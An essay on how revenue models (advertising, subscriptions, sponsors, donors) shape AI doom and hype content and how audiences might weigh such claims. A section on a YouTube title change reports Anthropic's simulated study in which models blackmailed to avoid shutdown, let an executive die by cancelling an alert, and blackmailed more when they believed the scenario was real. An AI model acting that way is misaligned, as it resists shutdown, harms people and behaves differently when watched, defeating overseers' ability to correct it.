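# How revenue models shape AI doom and hype content, and what this does to belief and trust

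## What AI doom and hype content is and who pays for it

Most people learn about artificial intelligence (AI) from articles, videos, podcasts, newsletters and books, and the people who make these usually earn money from them. Some sell advertising space, while others rely on subscriptions, book sales, donations or sponsors' fees. Several of the most quoted people run companies that sell AI. A revenue model is the way a publisher or creator earns income from an audience, and each model encourages them to say somewhat different things about AI. Critics bring up money most often when the message is that AI will bring disaster or that it will soon do nearly everything.

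Doom content means articles, videos, books or posts whose main message is that AI may cause catastrophe, anywhere from mass unemployment to human extinction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is a clear example. It argues that the race to build superhuman AI will end in extinction unless people stop it. Calling something doom content does not imply that it is wrong.

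Hype content presents AI's abilities or benefits as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence shows. Calling a claim hype is a judgement based on the evidence available when the claim was made. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives older examples from self-driving cars. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving in 2015 as almost a solved problem, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it "right now". Driverless taxis have since appeared in some cities, but that doesn't make the 2015 claim accurate. Thais uses a broader definition of hype, which covers any claim about AI's performance or capability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. Most forecasts would count as hype under that definition, including forecasts of extinction.

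The same piece of content can be both doom and hype. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the head of a company that sells an AI writing tool, published *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay that reportedly drew more than 80 million views. Shumer (2026) compared the moment to the weeks before Covid and told readers that no work done on a computer was safe in the medium term. Shumer also advised them to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT or Claude, and to follow Shumer's account for news of which model was best. Some of the essay's claims go well beyond the evidence. For example, Shumer wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, readers could be almost certain that it would do the task near perfectly in six months. In a reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) grant that AI completes long and complex tasks at record speed, but call the essay's tone and other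 conclusions irresponsible.

Doom and hype overlap because both claim that AI is powerful. A warning that AI will wipe out most office jobs implies that it can do most office work, which is what a seller of office software would like buyers to believe. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and insisted that AI builders' fears were no marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", since the risks and the financial rewards can both be real. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, go further, calling doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both expect AI to be inevitable, autonomous and powerful. Both groups do seem to expect powerful AI, but they can want opposite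 things done about it. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, wrote a book to try to prevent it, so they do not seem to think it is inevitable.

### Sources of income

A useful question to ask of any income is what the next dollar of it depends on.

Advertising revenue grows with views. YouTube pays creators 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on ordinary videos, and 45% of the revenue it allocates to them for short ones. Creators track their revenue per thousand views. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* defines this as what the creator receives after the platform's cut, averaged over all views, including those that showed no advertisement. It leaves out merchandise, most sponsorship deals and speaking fees. A view counts the same whether the viewer is alarmed or scoffing, so a creator who lives on advertising has good reason to work on the title and the thumbnail.

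Subscribers decide each month whether to keep paying, so publishers lose income when they disappoint them, and a stranger's click earns nothing until the stranger signs up. Merchandise, books, courses and talks depend on committed buyers, such as someone who will pay $30 for the hardcover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a small, convinced audience can be worth more than a large one that rarely buys.

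Sponsors and donors pay to spread a message further. A sponsor typically buys particular words or a mention, and the result is sponsored content whether or not the creator discloses the payment. A donor more often supports someone who is already spreading the message. Both sides of the AI argument receive this kind of money. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes campaigns that pay creators to spread fear of AI and one that pays $5,000 for each optimistic post.

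Companies that sell AI want both customers and investors. Portraying AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, helps them raise money but works badly on consumers, as Axios noted in *AI CEOs are scaring America*. Researchers who depend on such investment face a related pressure, which Thais, using a term from earlier work, calls the "novelty trap". Funders expect quick returns, so researchers gain by exaggerating the speed and originality of their work and playing down doubts about safety and reliability.

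### What a million views earns

Suppose a video about AI draws a million views, each from a different person. The figures below are assumptions, but two are based on real prices. AIR Media-Tech's *How Much Does YouTube Really Pay in 2026?* (2026) reports a median of $2.30 per thousand views across 300 channels that work with the company, which sells services to creators. The $5,000 fee matches the price 虎嗅网 gives for an optimistic post.

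| Source of income | Assumption | Income from a million views |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $2.30 per thousand views | $2,300 |
| Subscriptions | 0.1% of viewers start paying $10 a month | $10,000 in the first month |
| Sponsorship | Flat fee of $5,000 for the video | $5,000 |

The subscription figure is before any platform's cut. YouTube passes on 70% of membership revenue, which would leave $7,000. The subscription figure is also the least certain of the three. If only 0.01% of viewers subscribe, the first month brings in $1,000, less than advertising does. Advertising rates also vary widely. AIR Media-Tech found a median of $10.22 per thousand views for education and science channels and $2.33 for gadgets and technology, and a video about AI could fall under either heading. At the education rate, a million views earns $10,220 from advertising, about the same as the $10,000 estimated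 for the first month of subscriptions.

How long subscribers stay changes the comparison more than any of this. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months and pays $200, so the thousand people who signed up are worth $200,000. If the creator chooses a more lurid title that brings in 100,000 extra views, advertising on those views pays $230. But if the title also drives away two existing subscribers, who would each have paid another $200 on average, the creator loses $400 in subscriptions and is worse off overall. The sponsor's fee stays the same either way, although the sponsor will probably look at the view count before offering the next one.

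### Calibration

None of these payments depends on the speaker being proved right first. Advertisers pay on the day and subscribers pay monthly, but a forecast about 2030 can't be checked until 2030. Audiences therefore need a separate measure of how far to rely on a forecaster.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. If a commentator gives each of 40 dated predictions about AI a 70% chance and 28 come true, the commentator is perfectly calibrated on that set. A second commentator who gives each of the same predictions a 90% chance would need 36 to come true. This commentator is overconfident but probably sounds better informed.

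The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, quantifies the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first commentator scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The second scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

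The test applies equally to warnings and promises, but it requires many forecasts with probabilities attached, and public discussion of AI contains few. Shumer repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Because the prediction has no probability, we can eventually learn whether it was true, but not whether anyone's confidence in it was justified. When a forecaster does give a probability, such as a 10% warning, the event should fail to happen nine times out of ten, and the forecaster will then look foolish even if the odds were right. Extinction forecasts are even harder to test because nobody can build up a record on them, so listeners have to rely on the forecaster's reasoning and results on nearer-term questions.

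### Changing speakers and selecting them

Money can change what a person says. In *We're all content creators now*, the newsletter writer Rosie Spinks (2026) describes a series of offers, several from people with AI products to promote. One was $1,000 to let a stranger write a guest post. These offers were easy to refuse because readers' trust was worth far more to Spinks. A later offer that suited the newsletter better kept Spinks awake at three in the morning, looking for ways to justify it. A writer in that position might accept and slant a sentence or two, or might drift over several years towards whatever pays, without any single moment of dishonesty.

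Money can also determine which commentators the public hears, even if all of them say what they believe. Imagine 100 commentators, of whom ten are sure that AI will end in catastrophe, ten are sure that it will be wonderful, and eighty are unsure. Suppose each posts one video, which gets 100,000 views if the commentator is sure and 10,000 if not. The twenty who are sure get 2 million views in total and the eighty who are unsure get 800,000, so 20% of the commentators get 71% of the views.

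Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates* covers the risk of extinction from AI. Shapira's *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* reports more than $200,000 in donations to date, including $150,000 from one viewer, and about $5,000 a year from advertising. Production costs $150,000 a year, mostly for a producer's salary, so that one viewer gave the equivalent of a full year's production, while advertising would cover about 3% of it. Shapira had been reading Yudkowsky for 20 years, took no income from the show in 2024 or 2025, and has promised to take none in 2026 or 2027, so the donations probably didn't buy Shapira's opinions. They paid for a producer, which led to more guests, more episodes and a larger audience. Equally sincere people with other views but no such donor reach fewer listeners.

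As a remedy, disclosure helps a listener who suspects that a fee has changed what a speaker says. It helps much less when funding affects which speakers get a show, because even a complete and accurate list of Shapira's donors would not reveal who else might have had one.

### Motive and truth

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists what technology and media companies gain from talk of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Technology companies gain publicity, recruits, investment and influence over regulation. Media companies gain dramatic stories and some credibility, because people tend to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive. Well-meaning academics and campaigners can therefore serve corporate interests without intending to. The paper draws these benefits from earlier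 commentary and does not measure them. As the paper notes, the companies benefit whether or not the concern is valid, so these benefits are not evidence for or against it.

Writers on all sides overlook the difference between showing that someone has a motive for making a claim and showing that the claim is false. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) has a subtitle about a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, but such a campaign could exist even if AI were going to kill us all. Shumer suggests that people who still doubt AI's progress may have an incentive to play it down. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, very few claims would stand. Tenbarge's newsletter sells paid subscriptions, and the first item on the reading list from Bender and colleagues is a book of their own.

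A speaker's motive still helps show how much a statement should move a listener who has only the speaker's word to go on. That depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a listener initially thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and three speakers each say that it is. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief afterwards |
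|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the matter | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Earns money from warnings | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| Earns money from reassurance | 30% | 3% | 71% |

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The speaker with no stake is four times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, so the warning raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. The speaker who earns a living from warnings is almost as likely to warn when the danger isn't real, so the warning raises the listener's belief only slightly above 20%. A motive can make a statement nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the statement evidence for the opposite. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the danger must be false because someone profits from it. The same table works for promises, with "benefit" in place of "danger".

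Deciding how much to discount a claim for the speaker's motive is harder in practice, because it is not always clear which way the motive would bias the claim. An AI executive's warning may please investors and frighten customers, and, as Axios also acknowledges, it could be honest. A platform's selection of speakers calls for a different discount. Ten sincere people who give the same warning in one evening's viewing are weaker evidence than they seem if the platform would have found ten such people whether or not the warning was true.

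All of this applies to claims that a listener takes on trust. Shumer reports describing some software to an AI system, leaving the computer for four hours and returning to finished work that needed no corrections. People who have only Shumer's word for that should bear in mind that Shumer sells AI, but they don't need to consider this if they give the same tool a similar job and check the result.

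## Advertising and payment per view

A creator who relies on advertising earns more when more people see a video's title, click on it and keep watching. The title is the easiest part of a video to change. YouTube lets creators test several titles on viewers before choosing one, and news sites have done the same with headlines for more than a decade.

### From title to income

YouTube lets creators test up to three titles, three thumbnails or combinations of both on a video. PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails* reports that YouTube shows the versions equally for up to two weeks, then applies the one that brings the most watch time per impression (a single showing of a title to a viewer). Creators have used the thumbnail test more than 15 million times since 2023, according to Google's *Transform your creative journey with the latest YouTube Studio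 updates*.

When a creator tests different titles for a video, YouTube picks the winner by watch time, not by click-through rate, the share of people shown a title who click on it. Suppose it shows each of two titles 100,000 times. The first gets 5,000 clicks and viewers stay for an average of two minutes, which makes 10,000 minutes. The second gets 4,000 clicks and viewers stay for an average of three minutes, which makes 12,000, so the second title wins. Google's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that a good title keeps people from wasting time on the wrong videos. The rule penalises a title that the video can't live up to, but it doesn't penalise a false title that matches the video, such as one saying that AI will kill everyone next year on a video that argues the same.

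More clicks can then move an article higher on the screen, which brings more clicks. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) describes an experiment that randomised the order of political news articles and the engagement counts displayed with them. Moving an article from the bottom of the list to the top raised its predicted chance of a click by 141% to 162%. Replacing the lowest engagement counts with the highest raised it by 158% to 268%. A small early lead can therefore grow into a large one, but how fast depends on how strongly a platform's ranking responds to clicks, which the experiment did not measure.

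### The Upworthy trials

The best evidence on which headline wording attracts clicks comes from Upworthy, a US website that became famous for uplifting stories and click-bait headlines. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising ones. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports an average of 4.37 headlines per test. Upworthy showed each version to a random share of visitors, then showed the winner to everyone who came later. In one test, a plain headline about New York's last chance to preserve its water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions. Another, which cast Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to "Catastrophic Gas Fracking", got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, more than double the rate.

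Ye and colleagues also showed people pairs of headlines in which one had clearly outperformed the other, and asked which was catchier. The answers were not significantly better than guesses. An editor who wants the winning headline therefore has to run the test, and if alarming headlines win, the site will end up with them whether or not anyone there meant to alarm people.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of Upworthy's randomised trials, which included about 105,000 headline variants and produced about 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million impressions. They registered their hypotheses before they saw these data. Removing trials with only one headline and merging duplicates left 12,448 trials. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard dictionary. The most common negative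 words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wording.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise a click-through rate of 1.54% to about 1.58%. An editor would need a very large test to notice the difference. The effect appeared even though Upworthy marketed itself as a positive news outlet.

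Robertson and colleagues had also predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but found the opposite. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. Sadness words raised the odds by the same amount, and anger words had no clear effect. The trials are good evidence that negative headlines get slightly more clicks, but they don't support the common belief that frightening ones do. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may affect what people share, which others can see, more than what they choose to read.

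Research on sharing partly supports that idea. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024) reports that Brian Knutson and colleagues analysed nearly 30 million posts by news organisations on Twitter (now X) from 2011 to 2020 and found that highly arousing negative posts were the most likely to go viral. On Facebook, however, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, analysed 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries and found that negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant difference in shares. Both studies compare different stories with each other, so neither can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the event. Many people would also read about a disaster without wanting to "like" it. The Upworthy result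 is better evidence of cause and effect, but only for clicks.

The Upworthy data had one serious fault. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reports that about 22% of its tests probably did not assign headlines at random, most likely because a web cache served one version to everybody for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

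### What a word is worth

Upworthy got 5.7 million clicks from 370 million impressions, a click-through rate of about 1.54%. At that rate, a million impressions bring 15,400 clicks, and one more negative word increases that by 2.3%, or about 354 clicks. If each click counts as a view and a creator receives $5 per thousand views, the creator earns an extra $1.77. At $2.30 per thousand views, the median AIR Media-Tech reports for its channels, the creator earns an extra 81 cents.

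Other headline changes increase clicks more. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, a later analysis of the same archive, found that headlines combining negative wording with references to group identities had a 9.9% higher click rate. Choosing the best of several headlines has a larger effect. Chartbeat, which sells headline-testing software, says in *Headline Test to Success* that the winner of a five-way test typically gets over 50% more clicks per impression than the average headline, compared with about 23% more for a two-way test.

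The table applies each figure to the same million impressions at $5 per thousand views. The last row uses the lower figure for list position from the political news experiment, so it is only a rough guide to scale.

| Change | Rise in clicks | Extra clicks | Extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more negative word | 2.3% | 354 | $1.77 |
| Negative wording with group identity | 9.9% | 1,525 | $7.62 |
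| Best of five headlines instead of the average one | 50% | 7,700 | $38.50 |
| Top of the list instead of the bottom | 141% | 21,714 | $108.57 |

Part of the apparent gain from testing headlines is luck. An Upworthy headline received about 54 clicks on average during a test, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about seven. If four headlines were equally good, the one with the most clicks would still typically beat the average by about 14%. Chartbeat's more recent figures depend heavily on what is counted. In *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, which covers January to June 2025, winning headlines in tests without AI assistance had a 50% lift in click-through rate, but the average lift across all such tests was only 6%.

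Small real gains can still build up if a creator carries the winning style from one video to the next. If each round of testing raised clicks by a lasting 2.3%, the effect of one negative word, clicks would roughly double after 30 rounds (1.023³⁰ ≈ 1.98). Since a title has room for only a few negative words, later gains would have to come from something else, perhaps a stronger word or a bolder claim. That gives creators a reason to escalate, but audiences also get used to a style. Robertson and colleagues found that stories published later in Upworthy's life had lower click-through rates, possibly because the headlines had lost their novelty.

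Creators who rely on rules of thumb instead of testing may not do well. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) checked a broad range of advice from researchers and the industry against Upworthy's experiments. The features the advice named did affect clicks, but not always in the predicted direction.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. One of its videos covers an Anthropic experiment that tested whether AI models would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz told a gathering of creators in Berkeley that the video flopped at first. After Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn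 on humanity*.

At $2.30 per thousand, 10 million views would bring in $23,000, thousands of times the value of a negative word in the table. Much of that difference must come from YouTube showing the video to far more people, while the table holds impressions fixed. "Blackmail" and "murder" are both negative words, so a simple count of negative words would have predicted no gain from the swap. The swap was also a single change with no comparison group, and the video might have become popular anyway as news of the experiment spread. Creators are also more likely to tell a conference about the title change that worked than about the ones that didn't.

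Anthropic's study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), includes a lethal scenario. As Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes it, an executive who is due to switch the model off gets stuck in a server room, where heat and lack of oxygen are deadly. An alarm automatically alerts the emergency services, but the model can cancel the alert, and most of the models did. Willison calls the scenario "particularly contrived" but also uses the word "murdering" for what the researchers were testing. FOX 5 New York's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* describes the same result as letting humans die, and adds that nobody knows whether the models would act this way outside a simulation.

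The new title therefore had a basis in the research, and it pointed to a graver result than the old one did. Many people would call it murder to cancel a rescue knowing that someone will die. The video's opening lines, which Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) transcribes, are a larger problem. They tell viewers that an AI model "literally tried to murder a company employee", but the employee was fictional and nobody was in danger. The video's list of references still carries what appears to be an earlier title, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. That title also presents a fictional event as real, and it wrongly describes the target as a researcher rather than an employee. A title such as "Most AI models let an executive die in a simulation" would have been accurate and still alarming.

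According to the list of references, the video explains that an instruction not to endanger people or exploit their personal affairs cut the rate of blackmail from 96% to 37%. It also reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it believed the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it believed it was in a test. People who saw only the title learned none of this. At Upworthy, about 64 of every 65 impressions ended without a click, and if YouTube's rate is similar, far more people saw the word "murder" than heard the explanation.

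### Which videos about AI get views

The Upworthy trials ran from 2013 to 2015 and tell us little directly about AI. Clicks on "awful" in 2014 are a poor guide to how YouTube viewers respond to "extinction" in 2026. The newer experiments don't isolate AI content either, since Chartbeat's figures combine all subjects and *A Unified Choice Model* deals with political news. YouTube presumably holds results from thousands of title and thumbnail tests on AI videos. Publishing them by topic would show how viewers respond to AI doom and hype much better than anecdotes from successful creators do.

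Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, analysed the titles and descriptions of 157 popular English-language YouTube videos about AI and society. The study classed 23 videos under ethical and existential risks and 43 under advances and innovations. Words linked to creative projects and practical uses were associated with more views, likes and comments, as were words about AI changing the world, including "conscious", "unregulated" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can). Videos that speculated about the future tended to score lower on an index combining views, engagement and channel size.

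This is weak evidence against the idea that doom sells. The sample contains only videos that had already done well, so it can't show why others failed. Several of the words associated with high view counts, such as "lego", "flipbooks" and "monopoly", seem to come from individual hits. The titles also weren't assigned at random, so a famous creator who builds things with Lego would produce the same pattern.

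Even a perfect experiment on clicks would not show what viewers come to think. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt or what they believed afterwards.

### Advertising and the choice of subject

Advertising can also influence what a video is about. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2024) studied more than a million videos by over 15,000 German YouTubers and found that advertising made them less likely to copy popular content. This is the opposite of a long-standing worry that media companies funded by advertising will all copy whatever is most popular.

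At the time, YouTube allowed one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and set no limit for longer ones. Many creators did not know this until November 2015, when YouTube launched a tool that made the rule obvious. Some then began to make longer videos. Comparing them directly with the rest would be misleading, because the creators most interested in money might have changed their subjects anyway. Kerkhof therefore used the typical length of each creator's videos before the change. Creators whose videos usually ran nine minutes could stretch them to ten far more easily than those who made three-minute videos, and neither group had chosen its usual length with the rule in mind.

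Being allowed to add more advertising breaks made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to produce mainstream content. Kerkhof attributes this to viewers' dislike of advertisements. If dozens of channels cover the same subject, viewers can switch to one with fewer breaks, but a creator with an unusual subject can show more advertisements without losing viewers. The effect came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had enough income at stake to make a change worthwhile. In the working-paper version, Kerkhof (2021) also found that videos with more breaks got more views but a smaller share of likes.

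Kerkhof did not study videos about AI, but if the result carries over, advertising rewards an angle on AI that few others cover. Human extinction might be such an angle while only a handful of channels discuss it, and would stop being one as more took it up. A narrow practical topic, such as AI for beekeepers, might do just as well. Spartz has recently moved from covering the AI industry towards narrative videos about how superhuman AI could take over. This fits Kerkhof's pattern, but Spartz's explanation is that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Advertising may not be the main motive either, since AI safety groups also sponsor creators.

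### Mass-produced videos

Some people who make videos for advertising income have no message to promote. Adavia Davis, who left college in 2020, runs a network of YouTube channels whose videos come almost entirely from AI tools. Roytburg (2025) reports in *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire* that the network gets about 2 million views a day and brings in $40,000 to $60,000 a month. That is roughly $0.67 to $1.00 per thousand views, well below AIR Media-Tech's median. But a six-hour video can cost as little as $60 to make, so it can pay for itself after 60,000 to 90,000 views.

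Davis works hardest to increase watch time, calling it "the metric that's going to pay you". Some compilations flash a spider on screen for a split second so that viewers rewind to check what they saw. Short clips include deliberate spelling mistakes to tempt people to pause and post a correction. Watch time may be harder to game than clicks, but these tricks increase it without telling viewers anything true or useful.

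Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a computer science student in the Philippines, earned $9,000 in one month from AI-generated clips of a kitten and its muscular father, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. That is more than a year's pay in the entry-level job Garilao expects after graduating. Davis's most lucrative channel offers history documentaries to fall asleep to. Both producers can make almost anything and pay close attention to what earns money, so one might expect them to specialise in fear if it were the surest way to earn from advertising. But two successful producers are not a representative sample, and Davis has begun experimenting with horror stories for people to fall asleep to.

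Because videos are cheap to make, producers can test whole subjects as well as titles. For $6,000, someone with Davis's costs could publish 100 videos, each making a different claim about AI, and then make more of whichever five did best. The producer would not need an opinion on any of the claims. YouTube bars creators from earning money on "inauthentic" content, which includes mass-produced and repetitive videos, but Casey Fiesler, a professor who studies technology policy, told NPR that the rule does not explicitly target AI-generated material. Researchers at the video-editing company Kapwing, whom Roytburg cites, found that low-quality AI content makes up more than 20% of the videos YouTube shows to new users. They estimate that channels posting only this content together earn $117 million a year from advertising.

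### What advertisers avoid

Advertisers pull creators in the other direction, because few companies want their products next to a video about mass death. According to Kerkhof, YouTube's rules at the time required videos to be free of violence, sex and crime to carry advertisements. In early 2017 YouTube began to remove advertising automatically from videos about sensitive social issues, tragedy or conflict, and many creators reported losing more than half their income.

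A creator therefore has to weigh the extra views from an upsetting title against a lower payment for each one. If "murder" in a title halved the revenue per thousand views, the title would have to double the views to break even. By Spartz's account, it far more than doubled them. An ordinary negative word adds only 2.3% to clicks, so a fall in the advertising rate from $5 to $4.89 per thousand views would cancel the gain. The subject of a channel makes a much larger difference. The median rate that AIR Media-Tech found for education is more than four times the rate for gadgets, so someone who makes videos about AI may earn more by persuading advertisers that the channel is educational than by making its titles more frightening.

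## Paid subscriptions and loyal audiences

Because subscribers pay every month, a newsletter's income depends on how many people leave as well as how many join.

Suppose a newsletter costs $10 a month, gains 100 subscribers a month, and loses 5% of its subscribers each month. It grows until as many people leave as join, which happens at 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 subscribers. Together they pay $20,000 a month.

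If the writer gets the cancellation rate down to 4%, the newsletter levels off at 2,500 subscribers and $25,000 a month. To reach that level through growth alone, the writer would need 125 new subscribers a month instead of 100. If one new reader in a thousand subscribes, that means reaching 25,000 more new readers every month. Lowering the cancellation rate only requires persuading 20 to 25 more people a month to stay. At 4%, the newsletter would still take about 17 months to get halfway from 2,000 subscribers to 2,500.

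Real subscribers don't leave at a steady rate. In *What do news readers want?*, Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026) studied four years of web traffic and subscriptions at a daily newspaper in a large US city. Its most common offer was three months for 99 cents, then $14 a month. Across all offers, about half of subscribers stayed for at least a month after the introductory period, and more than a quarter were still there after six months. If 100 people took the common offer and left at those rates, they would pay about $99 for the first three months and roughly $3,000 over the next six. Martin and colleagues calculate that the newspaper would earn most by making the first three months free.

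### Two theories of slant

Publishers can keep subscribers from cancelling by telling them what they already believe. Two economic models predict that publishers will do this, but for different reasons.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed but dislike blatant slant. A publisher does best by reporting a weighted average of the two:

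n = [φ ÷ (χ + φ)] × b + [χ ÷ (χ + φ)] × d

Here n is the reported news, b is what readers believe, d is what the evidence indicates, φ is how strongly readers want their beliefs confirmed, and χ is how strongly they dislike slant. Suppose readers expect AI to eliminate 50% of office jobs in a decade and the evidence points to 10%. If φ and χ are equal, the publisher gives the impression that the figure is 30%, by leaving out facts rather than inventing them.

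Competition doesn't fix this. If all readers share the same belief, a second publisher slants as much as the first, and only the price falls. If readers disagree, two publishers move apart, because similar products have to compete on price. For example, if readers were spread evenly from −1 (AI is useless) to +1 (AI is about to take over), with the evidence at 0, a single publisher that served them all would report 0. Two rivals would slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief. If they gave equal weight to the evidence and these positions, they would report −0.75 and +0.75. Someone who read both could work out the truth, since each would print the facts that the other left out.

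In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), Gentzkow and Shapiro assume instead that readers want only the truth but can't tell directly which publishers are accurate. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper made a mistake. A publisher that wants to look accurate therefore has a reason to hold back surprising news, even when it believes the news is true.

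Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that some danger is real, and the publisher's information is right 80% of the time. If readers never learn the truth, the share of reassuring findings that the publisher turns into warnings is:

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) ÷ [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = 0.08 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 21%

where θ is the readers' belief (0.7) and π is the publisher's accuracy (0.8). If readers are only 60% sure of the danger, the share falls to 9%. The formula works just as well for readers who are 70% sure that there is no danger, in which case the publisher turns warnings into reassurance.

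The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to find out the truth later, and it disappears above a certain likelihood. In the 70% example, that threshold is about 31%, assuming the publisher has no prior opinion, excellent publishers are rare and income rises in proportion to readers' trust.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also expect competition to reduce slant, because a rival can expose a false report. They say this contradicts Mullainathan and Shleifer. But a correction only works if the first publisher's readers see it, and people who subscribe to a newsletter about the dangers of AI may not read one that mocks the idea that AI is dangerous.

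### Claims that readers can check

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict little slant in weather forecasts and sports coverage, where readers soon learn the result, and more in summaries of the evidence on global warming. Writing about AI includes both kinds of claim. Subscribers can check within months whether a newsletter was right that next year's models would pass a particular test, but a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2040 can't be proved wrong until that year has passed. It is also hard to disprove a promise that AI will eventually cure every disease or, unless a disaster happens, a claim that AI will never be dangerous.

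A writer who is careful about new models might therefore still be careless about the distant future. A good record on new models might show that the writer understands the technology, but it would be a poor guide to their honesty about the distant future.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, checking makes much less difference. Readers already know roughly how a publisher slants the news, and they pay anyway. A writer whose predictions about next year's AI models repeatedly fail could still keep subscribers who like the general message.

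Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, tested the two explanations in experiments with more than 7,000 US voters. The first used real Boston Herald articles about official estimates that a minimum wage bill would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and cut employment by 1.4 million jobs. Some participants learned that the newspaper had reported both figures, and others that it had reported only the job losses. Chopra and colleagues then offered everyone a free newsletter of the newspaper's economic coverage. A second experiment used a healthcare bill and an article that left out the figure favourable to Republicans.

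| Voters | Sign-ups when the paper reported both figures | Change when it left out the figure helpful to their side | Change when it left out the figure helpful to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | 18.1% (wage bill) | −8.6 points | −2.6 points, not significant |
| Trump voters | 19.1% (healthcare bill) | −5.2 points | +0.5 points, not significant |

Both groups recognised that the one-sided articles were less accurate. If they had cared only about accuracy, slant in either direction would have put them off. But slant in their favour didn't attract significantly more of them, which suggests that they did care about accuracy. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the desire for accuracy and the desire for favourable slant matter about equally.

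If readers of AI newsletters behave the same way, a writer loses little and gains little by leaving out facts that subscribers would dislike, but loses readers by leaving out facts they would welcome. But AI may differ from party politics, because many people haven't taken a side yet.

### When publishers depend more on subscribers

Publishers that switch to subscriptions often do so because their advertising income is falling, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Angelucci and Cagé, 2017) studies a case in which advertising fell for an outside reason. In 1967 the French government announced that it would allow advertisements on television. This hurt national newspapers, which carried many advertisements for brands, more than local ones, which relied on classified advertisements and nearby shops. The paper compares the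 two groups from 1960 to 1974.

Relative to local papers, the national papers lost 24% of their advertising revenue and cut the number of journalists by 21%. They cut the subscription price by 11% but did not change the newsstand price, and the share of subscribers among their readers rose by 23%. The space they gave to news did not change, so fewer journalists were filling it. Angelucci and Cagé explain that when each reader brings in less advertising revenue, a newspaper has less reason to spend money on reporting that attracts readers.

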